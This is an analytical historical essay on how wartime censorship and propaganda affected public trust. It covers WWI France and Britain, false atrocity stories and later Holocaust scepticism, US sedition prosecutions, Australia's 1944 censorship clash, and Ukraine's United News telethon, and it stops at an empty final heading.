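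The journalist Maurice Maréchal launched the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* in September 1915, gave up after two months, and relaunched it in July 1916. Its circulation grew from 40,000 in July 1917 to 100,000 just after the war. Readers voted on the worst "skull-stuffers", slang for propagandists, and chose Gustave Hervé and Maurice Barrès, both star columnists of the patriotic press. Maréchal's writers fully supported the soldiers and mocked civilians who demanded more fighting from a safe distance. The censors often cut material from the paper but never closed it after the relaunch. Readers who no longer believed the official communiqués could therefore say so and laugh about it while remaining patriotic.

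### Censors, propagandists and patriotic editors

Skull-stuffing is hard to blame on organised propaganda because the worst exaggerations came before it. Beurier dates propaganda aimed at the French public from January 1916, when the prime minister, Aristide Briand, created the Maison de la Presse to combine censorship with a supply of official news. The earlier exaggerations owed more to pre-war clichés about cheeky, resourceful French soldiers and to journalists' wish to reassure.

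In Britain, officials sometimes tried to restrain the newspapers. In September 1914 the Press Bureau asked editors to check atrocity stories carefully, because unfounded charges weakened the strong evidence already available. In March 1915 it complained about "exaggerated accounts of successes", including a London poster announcing the destruction of half the Hungarian army. Sir George Riddell, who represented the newspaper owners, answered that the press could only use the news it was given, and that the government was to blame if that news was incomplete.

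Riddell had a point, but he did not consistently defend free discussion. In October 1915 he complained to the Bureau that it was a scandal for a Glasgow newspaper to have published a letter sympathetic to pacifists. Sir Edward Cook, a journalist and by then one of the Bureau's two directors, replied that Riddell seemed to object to opinions, not to information useful to the enemy. The Bureau would have needed far greater powers to suppress opinions. War correspondents also censored themselves in return for access to the army. Some still wrote frankly about the trenches. According to an article on war correspondents in 1914-1918-online, the historian Stephen Badsey found that Field Marshal Haig, the British commander, complained that their descriptions were too vivid.

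French censors sometimes cut the truth as soldiers saw it. In one cartoon, a hospital doctor tells wounded men that they may go out only twice a week, and a patient replies that they went out of the trench as often as they had to. The censors refused the caption, according to a local history from Mons-en-Barœul.

Censorship also made it easier to publish inventions that officials had not ordered. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote propaganda leaflets for the United States Army in 1918, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that propaganda needs some barrier between the public and the event, and that censorship provides one. His example was the battle of Verdun. While the fighting was at its worst, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, and his staff debated the wording of the next day's communiqué. Its readers had no independent reports to compare it with. French officials share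 the blame for skull-stuffing because they kept out the reporters who could have corrected it.

### Atrocity stories, true and false

The most damaging stories had a basis in fact. Between August and October 1914 the German army deliberately killed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France, according to Alan Kramer's *Atrocities* in 1914-1918-online. Allied governments set up commissions to investigate, and Asquith ordered a British inquiry in September 1914, as The Western Front Association's *The Truth About German Atrocities?* (2008) recounts. Most official reports were roughly correct about the killings and their scale, but rumours, newspapers and propagandists added stories of German soldiers who cut off children's hands or crucified a Canadian.

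Invented atrocity stories made people doubt the other reports. The poet Robert Graves, who fought on the Western Front, recalled soldiers agreeing that the atrocity reports were "ridiculous". Most of the real killings had been shootings. But in a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Atrocities in the First World War*, Graves explained that by atrocities the soldiers meant rape, mutilation and torture, not the summary shooting of suspected spies or disobedient officials.

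The most famous invention appeared in the spring of 1917, when *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat. The story relied on a mistranslated German report about a plant that processed animal carcasses. In 1925 newspapers quoted John Charteris, the former head of British military intelligence on the Western Front, as saying in New York that he had made the story up. Charteris denied this at once, but in December the British government publicly accepted that the story was false.

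Historians still disagree about who was responsible. Neander's *The German Corpse Factory* (2013) attributes the story to British propagandists, who combined battlefield rumours with the mistranslation. Badsey's book of the same title (2019) argues that official propaganda experts opposed using the story because it was obviously false, and that the government's 1925 statement was a gesture of friendship towards Germany, made without knowing what had really happened in 1917. Even on this more favourable view, ministers refused to deny the story during the war. A government that controls much of the news can lose credibility by leaving uncorrected a false story that serves its interests.

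Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician who had opposed the war, collected this and many other stories in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928). A year earlier, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell had published *Propaganda Technique in the World War*, a study of how the warring governments managed opinion. According to Neander, scholars came to accept Ponsonby and Lasswell's view that propagandists had imposed atrocity stories on a gullible public.

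More recent historians dispute that picture. Adrian Gregory argues that most atrocity stories began as rumours and later reached the press. John Horne and Alan Kramer see them as a symptom of wartime passions more than a cause. Neander instead proposes a feedback loop, in which an editor printed a rumour, readers repeated it with the authority of print, and their letters became the next article. That seems to me to describe the press correctly, but it would not have helped the government much in the 1920s, because few readers could tell a rumour officials had tolerated from one they had started.

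In *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda*, Bruendel (2014) finds that in Germany, by contrast, the exposure of false stories strengthened the "stab in the back" myth, the claim that traitors at home had caused the country's defeat.

### Did the old lies make people doubt the Holocaust?

Early in September 1942 the Polish embassy in Washington received a telegram from Switzerland reporting that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The mass murder was real, but the soap story was false and closely resembled the tale of 1917.

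Several officials and journalists noticed the resemblance. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports from Poland reminded him of the corpse story, "a grotesque lie". In September 1944, after news of the liberated Majdanek camp had appeared around the world, the American magazine *The Christian Century* still called the parallel "too striking to be overlooked". The historian Walter Laqueur concluded that nobody wanted to be misled twice in one generation. Neander argues that the doubts delayed action that might have saved many lives.

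Despite the memory of 1917, some people took reports of the killings seriously. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, read the telegram and wrote in his diary that the horror was "a good deal more likely to be true" than in the last war. In June 1942 several newspapers reported that the Germans had murdered a million Jews, although Facing History & Ourselves' *What Did the World Know?* describes American journalists as generally cautious because they remembered the earlier false stories.

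On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments issued a joint declaration confirming that the Germans were exterminating the Jews (The National WWII Museum, *'Cold-Blooded Extermination'*). Soon afterwards Gallup asked Americans whether it was true or just a rumour that two million Jews had been killed in Europe. Of those polled, 47 per cent thought it was true, 29 per cent called it a rumour and 24 per cent had no opinion (Jewish Virtual Library, *U.S. Policy During WWII*).

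By late 1944 about three in four Americans believed the reports of mass murder, according to Gallup (1944), in *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans*, but few grasped the scale. The Germans and their collaborators had by then murdered more than five million Jews. *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*, by Greene and Newport, reports that just under a quarter of those who answered thought the number was above one million, and another 36 per cent thought it was 100,000 or fewer.

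People polled in 1943 were not asked why they doubted, so the poll cannot show that the earlier war was the reason. A crime of this size was hard to imagine in any case. Prejudice may also have played a part, since more than half of Americans had told Gallup in April 1938 that Europe's Jews were at least partly to blame for their own persecution.

American polling in September 1939 found that few people fully trusted news from Europe, but it also suggests that general distrust did not stop them from believing particular reports. When Britain correctly said that a German submarine had sunk the passenger ship *Athenia*, and Germany denied it, Gallup found that 60 per cent believed Germany was responsible and only 9 per cent believed it was not.

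The historian Michael Fleming offers a rival explanation for Britain's response. He argues that policymakers and the press knew what Auschwitz was for before the deportation of Hungary's Jews in the spring of 1944, and that British policy limited the circulation of such news. The Foreign Office feared, among other things, that attention to Jewish suffering would cause trouble in Palestine, which Britain then ruled. If Fleming is right, disbelief explains little of the government's inaction. The documents do show that memories of 1917 made some officials and journalists more sceptical. A similar effect on the wider public is plausible but unproven.

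### Lost credibility and surviving states

The press lost the most credibility in both countries. French journalists knew this and founded a union in March 1918, which adopted a code of ethics requiring them to take responsibility for what they published. Hodgson (2015) finds in *Propaganda Sheets?* that the First World War eroded British faith in newspapers and that the bombing of British cities in the next war eroded it further, because people could compare the reports with what they saw on their own streets. Average circulation still rose by 86.5 per cent between 1937 and 1947.

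The armed forces lost credibility too, since the French communiqués were official statements and the silence over the *Audacious* was an official decision. It is harder to tell how much the governments lost, because much of the evidence comes from the 1920s and 1930s, when disillusion with the war coloured people's memories. Beurier suggests that the French found it easier to blame the press and the censors for the carnage than to admit that the nation had largely consented to it.

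Both states survived public disbelief in the news. France's hardest test came in May and June 1917, when soldiers in many divisions refused to attack after a failed offensive. They demanded leave, better conditions and peace, but most went on holding the trenches. When Clemenceau became prime minister that November, he sharply reduced political censorship, which he had faced as an editor, but kept military and diplomatic censorship. In December 1918, British voters kept their wartime prime minister, David Lloyd George, in office with a huge majority. However, both countries had just won the war, and victory may have repaired any damage from censorship.

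The authorities censored political opinion much more freely in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, than in Britain. Between 1917 and 1919 the Press Bureau also sent British editors ten notices intended to suppress news of Sinn Féin, the party that wanted an independent Irish republic. One, in May 1918, covered a speech in support of Arthur Griffith, the party's candidate in a by-election in East Cavan, which he won. In the general election that December, Sinn Féin took 73 of Ireland's 105 seats, and its members refused to sit in the British Parliament. Britain had lost legitimacy in Ireland as well as credibility, but the executions that followed the Easter Rising of 1916 and the threat of conscription in 1918 explain this better than censorship does.

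## Laws used against wartime critics in the United States and Australia

In the First World War the American government asked newspapers to censor themselves, but it also used the criminal courts and the postal service against people who opposed the war. Citizens who think a security law is shielding politicians from criticism may stop believing the government, and may also stop accepting the authority of the politicians and of the courts and police who enforce the law. The Australian government faced a similar accusation in April 1944, when its censors seized newspapers in a dispute over censorship.

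### The Espionage and Sedition Acts

The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and Congress passed the Espionage Act in June. The Act covered speech as well as spying. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, it created three offences: making false statements intended to interfere with military operations, causing insubordination in the armed forces, and obstructing enlistment.

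In 1918 Attorney General Thomas Gregory asked for fairly minor changes to the wording of the Espionage Act. Congress went much further and passed the amendments known as the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the American form of government, the Constitution or the armed forces. Prosecutors had previously needed to connect a person's words to some harm to the war effort, at least on paper, but under the amendments an insult could be enough.

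The 1917 Act also let the Postmaster General ban from the mail anything that advocated resistance to any federal law. An encyclopedia article, *Espionage and Sedition Acts of World War I*, describes this as near-dictatorial control over the circulation of smaller newspapers and magazines, which depended on the post to reach subscribers. In the summer of 1917 the New York postmaster refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine. A federal judge, Learned Hand, ordered him to accept it, but a higher court suspended the order within weeks. The Post Office then withdrew the magazine's cheap postal rate, arguing that it had missed an issue and was no longer a regular periodical. The magazine closed by the end of the year. In all, the Post Office denied mailing privileges to 74 newspapers, according to Milestone Documents' *Sedition Act*.

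Federal prosecutors brought more than 2,000 cases under the Espionage Act and won at least 1,055 convictions, according to the encyclopedia article *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*. None of the wartime convictions was for spying or sabotage. 1914-1918-online's *Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (USA)* counts over 1,900 court proceedings about free speech during and after the war, so the two totals probably cover slightly different sets of cases. Prosecutors concentrated on the political left, but Milestone Documents notes that some ordinary people also used the law to settle private scores by informing on neighbours and relatives.

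### Eugene Debs

Eugene Debs, a former railway union leader, had run for president four times as a Socialist. Milestone Documents' *Eugene V. Debs* explains that by 1918 censorship had wiped out the Socialist newspapers that carried his writing, so he went on a speaking tour instead. Keeping the newspapers out of the mail led him to speak in public, where government agents could take down what he said.

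On 16 June 1918 Eugene Debs spoke at a Socialist picnic in a park in Canton, Ohio. A workhouse beside the park held three Socialists convicted of inciting resistance to the draft. Debs told the crowd that he had to be "extremely careful, prudent" about his words. He then said that the working class did the dying in wars but had never had a voice in declaring one. Longacre (2017), in *Free Speech on Trial*, reports that the Justice Department had sent a stenographer to write down as much of the speech as possible and a soldier stationed at an Ohio army camp to take photographs.

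Much of the press was hostile. The *Washington Post* ran the headline "Debs Invites Arrest" (quoted in Bunk 2018), and the *Chicago Tribune* told readers that the government might get Debs. Federal officers arrested him in Cleveland two weeks after the speech on a ten-count indictment that included a charge of trying to cause mutiny in the armed forces.

Debs's trial opened on 10 September. The prosecution produced the stenographer's record and the soldier's photographs, which showed a bandstand with no patriotic decoration. Debs's lawyers called no witnesses and let him address the jury. He offered to retract any untrue statement in the speech, but said it contained none. The jury convicted him on three counts on 12 September, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. He stayed free during his appeal, which the Supreme Court rejected on 10 March 1919, four months after the war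 ended.

Debs ran for president again in 1920 from the federal penitentiary in Atlanta, and his supporters promoted him as "Convict 9653". 1914-1918-online reports that President Woodrow Wilson had pardoned some other radicals but refused to release Debs before the election. Debs received over 913,000 votes, and Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, freed him at Christmas 1921.

The numbers don't support reading Debs's 1920 vote as a public verdict on his prosecution. He had won about 900,000 votes in 1912, before women could vote in most states. The electorate was much larger in 1920, so his share fell from about 6 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. The Socialist movement had also split, with many members leaving to form communist parties, though both factions voted for Debs. The result shows that his followers stayed loyal while he was in prison, and that at least nine in ten voters had other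 priorities.

### The Abrams dissent

The Supreme Court ruled on none of the free speech cases until after the Armistice, so during the war the lower courts decided what people could safely say. In early 1919, the Court unanimously upheld the convictions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinions, including the one that upheld Debs's prison sentence. That November, Holmes dissented in *Abrams v. United States*.

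Jacob Abrams and his four co-defendants, all immigrants from Russia, printed about 5,000 leaflets in English and Yiddish in August 1918. The leaflets attacked Wilson for sending troops to Russia and called for a general strike. The defendants threw some of them from a window in New York. The trial judge imposed sentences of up to twenty years.

In *Abrams v. United States*, seven justices upheld the convictions. Writing for them, Justice John Clarke argued that the defendants had wanted to stop munitions production at a critical point in the war. He also objected to a passage in their Yiddish leaflet, reprinted by Teaching American History, that told Russian immigrants to "throw away all confidence" in the American government. Clarke wrote that the passage was obviously meant to make them deaf to patriotic appeals. The defendants were therefore condemned partly for encouraging distrust of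 the government.

Holmes replied that the government could punish an opinion only if it created a danger of immediate harm or the speaker intended to cause such harm. Congress could not forbid "all effort to change the mind of the country". Holmes thought nobody could suppose that "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" would hinder the army. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States* explains that the defendants also lacked the necessary intent, because they wanted to help Russia, not Germany. Holmes argued more generally that people have often fought for beliefs that later turned out to be wrong, so a society finds the truth more reliably by letting ideas compete than by letting officials choose among them.

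Holmes insisted that the earlier convictions, including Debs's, had been correct. Many scholars doubt that his two positions are consistent, and Teaching American History attributes the change to his correspondence with colleagues and intellectuals in the months between the cases.

The dissent had no legal force, and only Justice Louis Brandeis joined it. Abrams and the others still went to prison. But over the following decade Holmes and Brandeis developed the argument in further cases, and the Court eventually adopted it, according to Milestone Documents' *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr.: Dissent in Abrams v. United States*. In 1969 the Court went further and ruled that a state could punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. The dissent also had a more immediate use, because opponents of the prosecutions could now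 quote a Supreme Court justice when they attacked the law on constitutional grounds.

### The Sydney newspapers, April 1944

Australia's wartime press censorship was compulsory. Censors could order editors to submit copy and could forbid its publication. Newspapers had been fighting the censors for some time when, in August 1942, they won a dispute over statements by the opposition politician W. M. Hughes, who wanted a more aggressive war in the Pacific. *Free Press*, in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive Papers Past, credits the newspapers' united front. The Wairarapa Times-Age (1944) reported that in January 1944 the publisher of the Sydney *Daily Telegraph* asked the High Court to strike down an order that made the paper submit everything it intended to print. Members of parliament also objected to the censors, and one complained in February that they were opening mail for reasons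 unrelated to security, according to Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1944).

The dispute came into the open in April, after the Minister for Information, Arthur Calwell, criticised the press. The censors cut much of a reply by the president of the newspaper proprietors' association and banned a *Sunday Telegraph* editorial on the subject. The Press's *Censorship in Australia* (1944) reports that the censors told newspapers to fill the blank spaces left by the cuts. French newspapers in the previous war had often appeared with white gaps, so readers could at least see that something was missing. The *Sunday Telegraph* refused to fill its gaps, and Commonwealth officers seized the paper on Sunday 16 April.

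The next day all four Sydney dailies and newspapers in Melbourne and Adelaide printed the banned material. Each paper explained that its lawyers considered publication lawful and that it had no other way to test the censor's order, according to a report in Papers Past. Officers stopped the Sydney papers from going on sale. The same day, the High Court granted a temporary injunction that barred the censors from prohibiting the articles. On Tuesday the *Daily Telegraph* ran its suppressed story under the headline "Abuse of Censorship Exposed". The *Sydney Morning Herald* called the seizure an outrage in the style of "totalitarian dictatorships".

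The Court never decided whether the censors had exceeded their powers. When the newspapers' motions came up on Friday 21 April, the judges said Monday's order had already dealt with them. Papers Past's *Censorship Case* records that counsel for the newspapers was content because the articles were in print. The government's prosecutions and the newspapers' claims for damages were still pending a few days later.

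A new censorship code followed on 16 May, requiring censors to issue every direction "solely by reference to the requirements of defence security" at the time of publication. On 5 August Japanese prisoners of war broke out of a camp at Cowra, in New South Wales, and more than 200 of them died. The censor in Sydney forbade newspapers to mention the prisoners' nationality or hint at violence. The *Sunday Telegraph* submitted two pieces of copy, and the censor cut about three-quarters of the second. The paper then printed forbidden material, including passages it had never submitted.

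In the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number 1733*, a government lawyer advised the prime minister that the censor had acted within the new code. The lawyer reasoned that news of the breakout might endanger Australians held by Japan, and that the military or other government authorities, not a newspaper, should judge what defence security required. The lawyer added that the *Sunday Telegraph* could expect no sympathy from the other newspapers, which had cooperated. The whole Sydney press had defied the censors in April, but only one paper did so in August, when the rule was narrower and the military reason was plausible. However, the advice also relied on a clause that let "defence security" include some of Australia's relations with other countries, which a less scrupulous censor could have interpreted very broadly.

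### Why Australia settled faster

Australia's censors had taken on the Sydney dailies, which could fight back because they had lawyers, money and a large readership, and acted together. Most Americans convicted under the Espionage Act were socialists, anarchists or others with few powerful friends. American newspapers had little reason to defend them, and some encouraged their arrest. The Post Office had often stopped delivering the papers that did sympathise with them.

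The courts also acted differently. *The Masses*, like the Sydney newspapers, won an order from a judge, but a higher court overturned it. Australia's highest court intervened within hours, while the US Supreme Court did not rule on American defendants' cases until 1919, when it ruled against them.

Australia's restrictions were also easier to reverse. The government could put things right by allowing the articles to appear and rewriting the code, whereas a prisoner serving a ten-year sentence in the United States could still be in his cell, and the campaign for his release could continue, long after the emergency was over. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in December 1920, but in January 1922 the Senate was still asking the Attorney General for information about the people the government had prosecuted.

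Finally, the Australian censors had suppressed criticism of their own department, which made their motive look self-serving to almost anyone. American juries in 1918 could believe that strikes and resistance to the draft would help Germany. Japan was also less likely to invade Australia by April 1944, whereas Americans in 1918 were reading casualty lists from the war's last major battles.

One case on each side is not enough to show which difference mattered most. The Australian settlement also did not persuade everyone. According to Historic Hansard, Calwell still insisted in November 1944 that the law had been on the government's side, and that the High Court would have ruled very differently if another government had taken the same action. A minister was accusing the country's highest court of partiality, which is the kind of damage to institutions that critics of censorship usually expect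 from the public.

### How German Americans responded

The best measurements of how a targeted group responded are of Americans of German descent, because nobody polled American Socialists about their trust in the government in 1920.

Before the war, Germans were the largest foreign-born group in the United States and had a good reputation. After the country entered the war in April 1917, mobs forced some of them to buy war bonds or kiss the flag, and a mob in Collinsville, Illinois, lynched a German immigrant, Robert Prager. Federal law required foreign-language newspapers to translate their war news into English. Twenty-three states barred elementary schools from teaching in foreign languages, or from teaching the languages at all, between 1917 and 1923.

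These were language laws, not news censorship. They can show how members of a minority respond, years later, to a restriction aimed at them, but not how people react when a government suppresses reports from the front.

In *Backlash* (2016), Vasiliki Fouka, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared Indiana and Ohio, which in 1919 banned German by name from elementary schools, including private and church schools, with neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law. Fouka identified nearly 31,000 American-born men with German-born parents who lived near the borders between these states in 1920, and traced about 14,600 of them in the 1930 or 1940 census. Fouka also used army enlistment records for 1940 to 1942 to identify which men from the four states had volunteered.

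Men born before about 1903 had left school by the time of the ban, while younger men could have been taught under it. Fouka used difference-in-differences, comparing the gap between younger and older men in Indiana and Ohio with the same gap in Michigan and Kentucky.

Men who were of school age under the ban were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, a large effect given that only 13 per cent of the younger men volunteered. They were also 7 to 9 points more likely to marry within their ethnic group, and they gave their children more German names. Fouka compares the size of this last change to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted.

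Fouka argues that the harm came from the bans on German in Indiana and Ohio, rather than from the greater hostility to Germans that may have led those states to pass them. Historians describe equally fierce anti-German campaigns in Michigan, where the ban failed largely by accident. Hostility also peaked during the war, when it would have affected the older men most. The laws had no such effect on the sons of Italian immigrants.

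Fouka's study covers only four states, and its sample of enlisted men with German parents is small. Fouka did not know which boys had attended schools that taught in German, though this probably makes the estimates too low. Fouka also reassigned the laws at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large. The results for names and volunteering held up, but the result for marriage was less secure.

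The most likely explanation is that parents made up at home for what schools no longer provided. The effect on children's names was strongest in counties where Germans were a small minority and parents could not count on neighbours to pass on the culture. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose churches valued German most. Boys under the ban did not get less schooling, so a worse education does not explain the results. Slides by Fouka (2023), *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, add evidence that Sunday schools and German-language church services also replaced some of what schools had stopped providing.

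Some kinds of pressure led German Americans to play down their identity rather than hold on to it. In *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?*, Fouka (2019) found that German immigrants reacted to wartime hostility by trying to look more American. Their applications for citizenship rose to more than double the pre-war average, and they gave their children names that sounded less German. Ferrara and Fishback (2020), in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*, found that Germans also disproportionately left counties with strong anti-German feeling.

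The seemingly contradictory findings on names could both be true. German names could have become rarer everywhere after 1917 and still remained more common among fathers who had gone to school under the ban than among similar fathers in Michigan or Kentucky. Adults who faced angry neighbours may also have had more to gain from blending in than children whose parents were quietly teaching them German at home. An official who saw only the citizenship applications would have thought the pressure was working.

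*Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?* (Lleras-Muney and Shertzer, 2015) found much less dramatic effects on immigrants in general. It used census data from 1910 to 1930, and later records for the same generations, to study laws that made English the language of instruction. The laws raised literacy by at most about 3 per cent among immigrant children overall, and by about 7 per cent in central cities. They had no measurable effect on whether those children later became citizens or veterans, and no reliable effect on their earnings.

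Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied foreign-born children from every country, under laws that mostly did not single out German, while Fouka studied the American-born sons of Germans under two laws that did. A strong reaction in one group can disappear in an average across all immigrants. The veteran figures are also a poor test of willingness to fight, because they come from the 1940 census, before the United States entered the Second World War, when only 2 per cent of the men in the sample were veterans.

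Lleras-Muney and Shertzer give one reason not to credit the laws with too much. The share of public high school students learning German fell from about 20 per cent in 1910 to less than 1 per cent by 1922, and the subject disappeared faster in states without an English-only law. Social pressure evidently did a great deal without legislation.

### The targets and everyone else

The measurable loss was mainly among the people the laws targeted, and even there the evidence concerns identity and behaviour rather than whether they accepted the government's authority. A man who waited for the draft instead of volunteering might have accepted the government's right to call him up but not wanted to fight his relatives. But governments at war depend on people doing more than the law requires, and young German Americans under the ban did less of this.

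There is no comparable evidence for the wider American public. Juries convicted critics of the war, newspapers approved, and after the war people argued about whether Debs was a traitor or a martyr. Wilson's party lost the 1920 election heavily, but voters were also angry about prices, strikes and the peace settlement, and no poll separated the effect of the prosecutions from these. In Australia, the reports of "enormous interest" in the censorship dispute came from newspapers, which had a stake in it. Australians re-elected the Labor government in 1946, with Calwell still a minister, so any anger had either faded or mattered less than other issues.

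No one can count the people who read about a ten-year sentence and kept their opinions to themselves. Some of them may have trusted the government less afterwards, but their silence would have looked like agreement.

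## Ukraine's shared news programme since 2022

Pollsters kept working in Ukraine after Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, so researchers have data on what even citizens who did not speak out thought of the government's wartime controls. The most visible of these controls is United News, a round-the-clock television programme that Ukrainians call the telethon. It replaced the rival news broadcasts of the country's biggest channels, and its record shows what can happen to public trust when a state absorbs independent outlets.

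### How rival channels became one

Before the war a handful of wealthy businessmen owned the most popular channels and used them to compete for political influence, as Dutsyk and Umland explain in *Between Freedom and Censorship* (2025). On the first day of the invasion the big television groups put out their own special programmes. On 25 February three of them, Starlight Media, 1+1 Media and Inter Media, began broadcasting together with the parliament's channel, Rada. The public broadcaster, Suspilne, and another private group, Media Group Ukraina, also joined. The members take turns filling time slots on the shared channel with their own presenters and reports.

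Journalists and the public at first welcomed the idea of a shared news programme. In March 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on a "unified information policy" under martial law. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the decree among Ukraine's wartime media rules. On the programme's first anniversary Zelensky credited it with building public unity and trust, according to the President of Ukraine's *President held an online meeting with representatives of the United News telethon* (2023).

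Channel 5, Priamyy and Espreso TV, three channels critical of the government, had no part in the shared news programme. Petro Poroshenko, the former president whom Zelensky defeated in 2019, had sold Channel 5 and Priamyy a few months before the invasion, but Dutsyk and Umland write that he keeps indirect influence over them. On 4 April 2022 the authorities ended all three channels' digital broadcasts without giving a reason. Since then viewers have needed a satellite dish, an internet connection or, in some cases, foreign cable to watch them. Even if the government had a sound reason, its silence left people free to suppose that it was punishing a rival.

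The state pays for the telethon. Dutsyk and Umland put its 2024 budget at about 465 million hryvnias (€10.5 million). The civic movement Chesno put it at about a billion hryvnias, perhaps by counting more items (*Movement "Chesno" published results of survey on attitude of Ukrainians*, 2024). 112.ua's *DW*, summarising an analysis by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that the state had allocated more than 1.6 billion hryvnias to the private producers since February 2022. That is more than the annual budget of all the public broadcaster's television and radio stations.

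Channel 5 used the same number in November 2026 in *"Друг" Зеленського ціною в 1,6 мільярда* ("Zelensky's 'friend' at a cost of 1.6 billion"). The title plays on Zelensky's 2023 remark that the telethon was a friend he trusted. Channel 5 has a stake in this dispute, since it lost its digital slot while its competitors received public money. Its figure matches Deutsche Welle's, but Deutsche Welle's analysis is about two years older, so the true total is probably higher by now.

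Two members have since left, Suspilne in May 2024 and Rada in January 2026. In its 2024 report on Ukraine's bid to join the EU, the European Commission criticised the telethon's government funding and lack of objectivity. The culture minister replied that the state would stop supporting it after martial law ended. Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs parliament's committee on freedom of speech, did not want to wait until then. In February 2025 he said at a discussion held by the Institute of Mass Information (IMI), a Ukrainian press-freedom group, that the programme had served its purpose.

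### Who appears on it

Detector Media, a Ukrainian organisation that monitors the press, has counted the telethon's guests since May 2022. For February 2026, Pivtorak, Krumin and colleagues (2026) counted 907 conversations with guests, of which only 46 were with national politicians. In 44 of those 46, or 96 per cent, the guest came from the President's Office, the Cabinet or Servant of the People, Zelensky's party. The other two were with a member of the Holos party and a deputy speaker of parliament who is formally independent.

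That percentage rests on about a twentieth of the month's conversations. It also leaves out spokesmen for regional administrations, who were among the most frequent guests but were not counted as politicians. The figures for topics may be more revealing. One conversation on the telethon that month was about Ukrainian politics, compared with 125 on Suspilne's main channel, which invited both government parties and the opposition. The telethon may have helped the government more by keeping domestic politics off the air than by arguing its case.

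Batkivshchyna, the party of the former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko, had been the nominal opposition party that viewers saw most, but it disappeared from the guest list after a criminal case against her. Pivtorak and colleagues call this censorship. A former telethon journalist, Yevhen Lesnoy, wrote on Detector Media's site that his managers had banned the subject of Poroshenko's party, European Solidarity, because it had channels of its own. Pryamyi's *Ukrainians no longer trust the "Yedine Novosti" telethon* (2025) repeated his account. Pryamyi, which Dutsyk and Umland call Priamyy, has as much at stake as Channel 5, but European Solidarity's absence from Detector Media's count fits what Lesnoy described.

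### How far trust fell

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) polled Ukrainians about the telethon repeatedly during the programme's first two years, and other pollsters have done so since.

| Date | Pollster | Share who trusted the telethon |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | KIIS | 69% |
| October 2023 | KIIS | 48% |
| December 2023 | KIIS | 43% |
| February 2024 | KIIS | 36% |
| April 2025 | Rating Group | 18% |
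| May–August 2025 | InMind | 38% |

The first three figures appear in NV's *Trust in national telethon United News continues to fall* (2023), and the fourth in Ukrainian News' *Only every third Ukrainian trusts United News telethon* (2024). Distrust of the telethon rose from 12 per cent in May 2022 to 47 per cent in February 2024, when for the first time more people distrusted it than trusted it.

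The two trust figures for 2025 measure different things. Komersant's *Telethon breaks anti-records* reports a national Rating Group poll in which 18 per cent trusted the programme, 39 per cent distrusted it, and 43 per cent were unsure or could not answer. For Internews Ukraine's *Ukrainian Media* (2025), InMind questioned 1,649 people in cities of more than 50,000, and its 38 per cent trust figure apparently covers only those who had heard of the telethon. Neither figure can extend the KIIS series. Internews Ukraine's own figure for 2024 was 37 per cent, which suggests that the collapse in trust had stopped by then.

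The telethon's audience share also fell, from 11 per cent at the start of 2023 to under 8 per cent in September 2024, according to figures from the ratings company Nielsen cited by Deutsche Welle. But people sometimes keep watching programmes they distrust. In the 2025 survey the total audience was 53 per cent, up from 47 per cent a year earlier, though only 38 per cent thought the telethon should continue and 48 per cent wanted it to end.

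### The programme or the war?

A fading rally effect could cause a fall like this one even if the programme had no faults. Trust in the government and the parliament roughly tripled during 2022, according to a KIIS poll reported by Euromaidan Press (2023). KIIS found that trust in the president then fell from 84 per cent in December 2022 to 45 per cent in December 2024, a drop that the Russian state outlet RT publicised. Trust in the telethon fell 33 points in 21 months and trust in the president fell 39 points in 24, so on these numbers alone the telethon's decline was not unusual.

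The KIIS poll of February 2024 broke down trust in the telethon by trust in the president. Among those who distrusted Zelensky, 12 per cent trusted the telethon and 72 per cent did not, according to Komersant's *Ukrainians no longer trust telethons* (2024). Among those who trusted him, 48 per cent trusted the telethon and 33 per cent did not.

If every Ukrainian had trusted the president that month, and had trusted the telethon at the same rate as his actual supporters, trust in the telethon would have been 48 per cent, still 21 points lower than in May 2022. By this rough estimate, the president's loss of supporters explains about 12 points of the 33-point fall. Most of the fall must have happened among people who still trusted him, a third of whom had come to distrust the programme, which his government paid for.

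That does not prove the format was at fault, because Ukrainian media in general were losing trust. In Rating Group's polls, trust in the media rose from 29 to 51 per cent in 2022 but had fallen to 27 per cent by 2024. The telethon made up much of television news, so it may have caused some of that wider decline. Corruption scandals had also returned to the news by the end of 2022, and a long-awaited counter-offensive failed in 2023. Either could have made people distrust official bulletins.

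The 2025 survey is stronger evidence against the telethon itself. In one year, trust in the President's Office as a source of news rose from 44 to 51 per cent, in the government's website and profiles from 41 to 47, and in traditional media from 47 to 53. Trust in the telethon rose by one point, well within the margin of error. If opinion of the telethon had depended only on the public mood about the war, trust in it should have recovered too. Viewers seem to have objected to something about the programme itself. Its narrow range of voices is a likely reason, but the surveys did not test this.

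### Did the loss spread?

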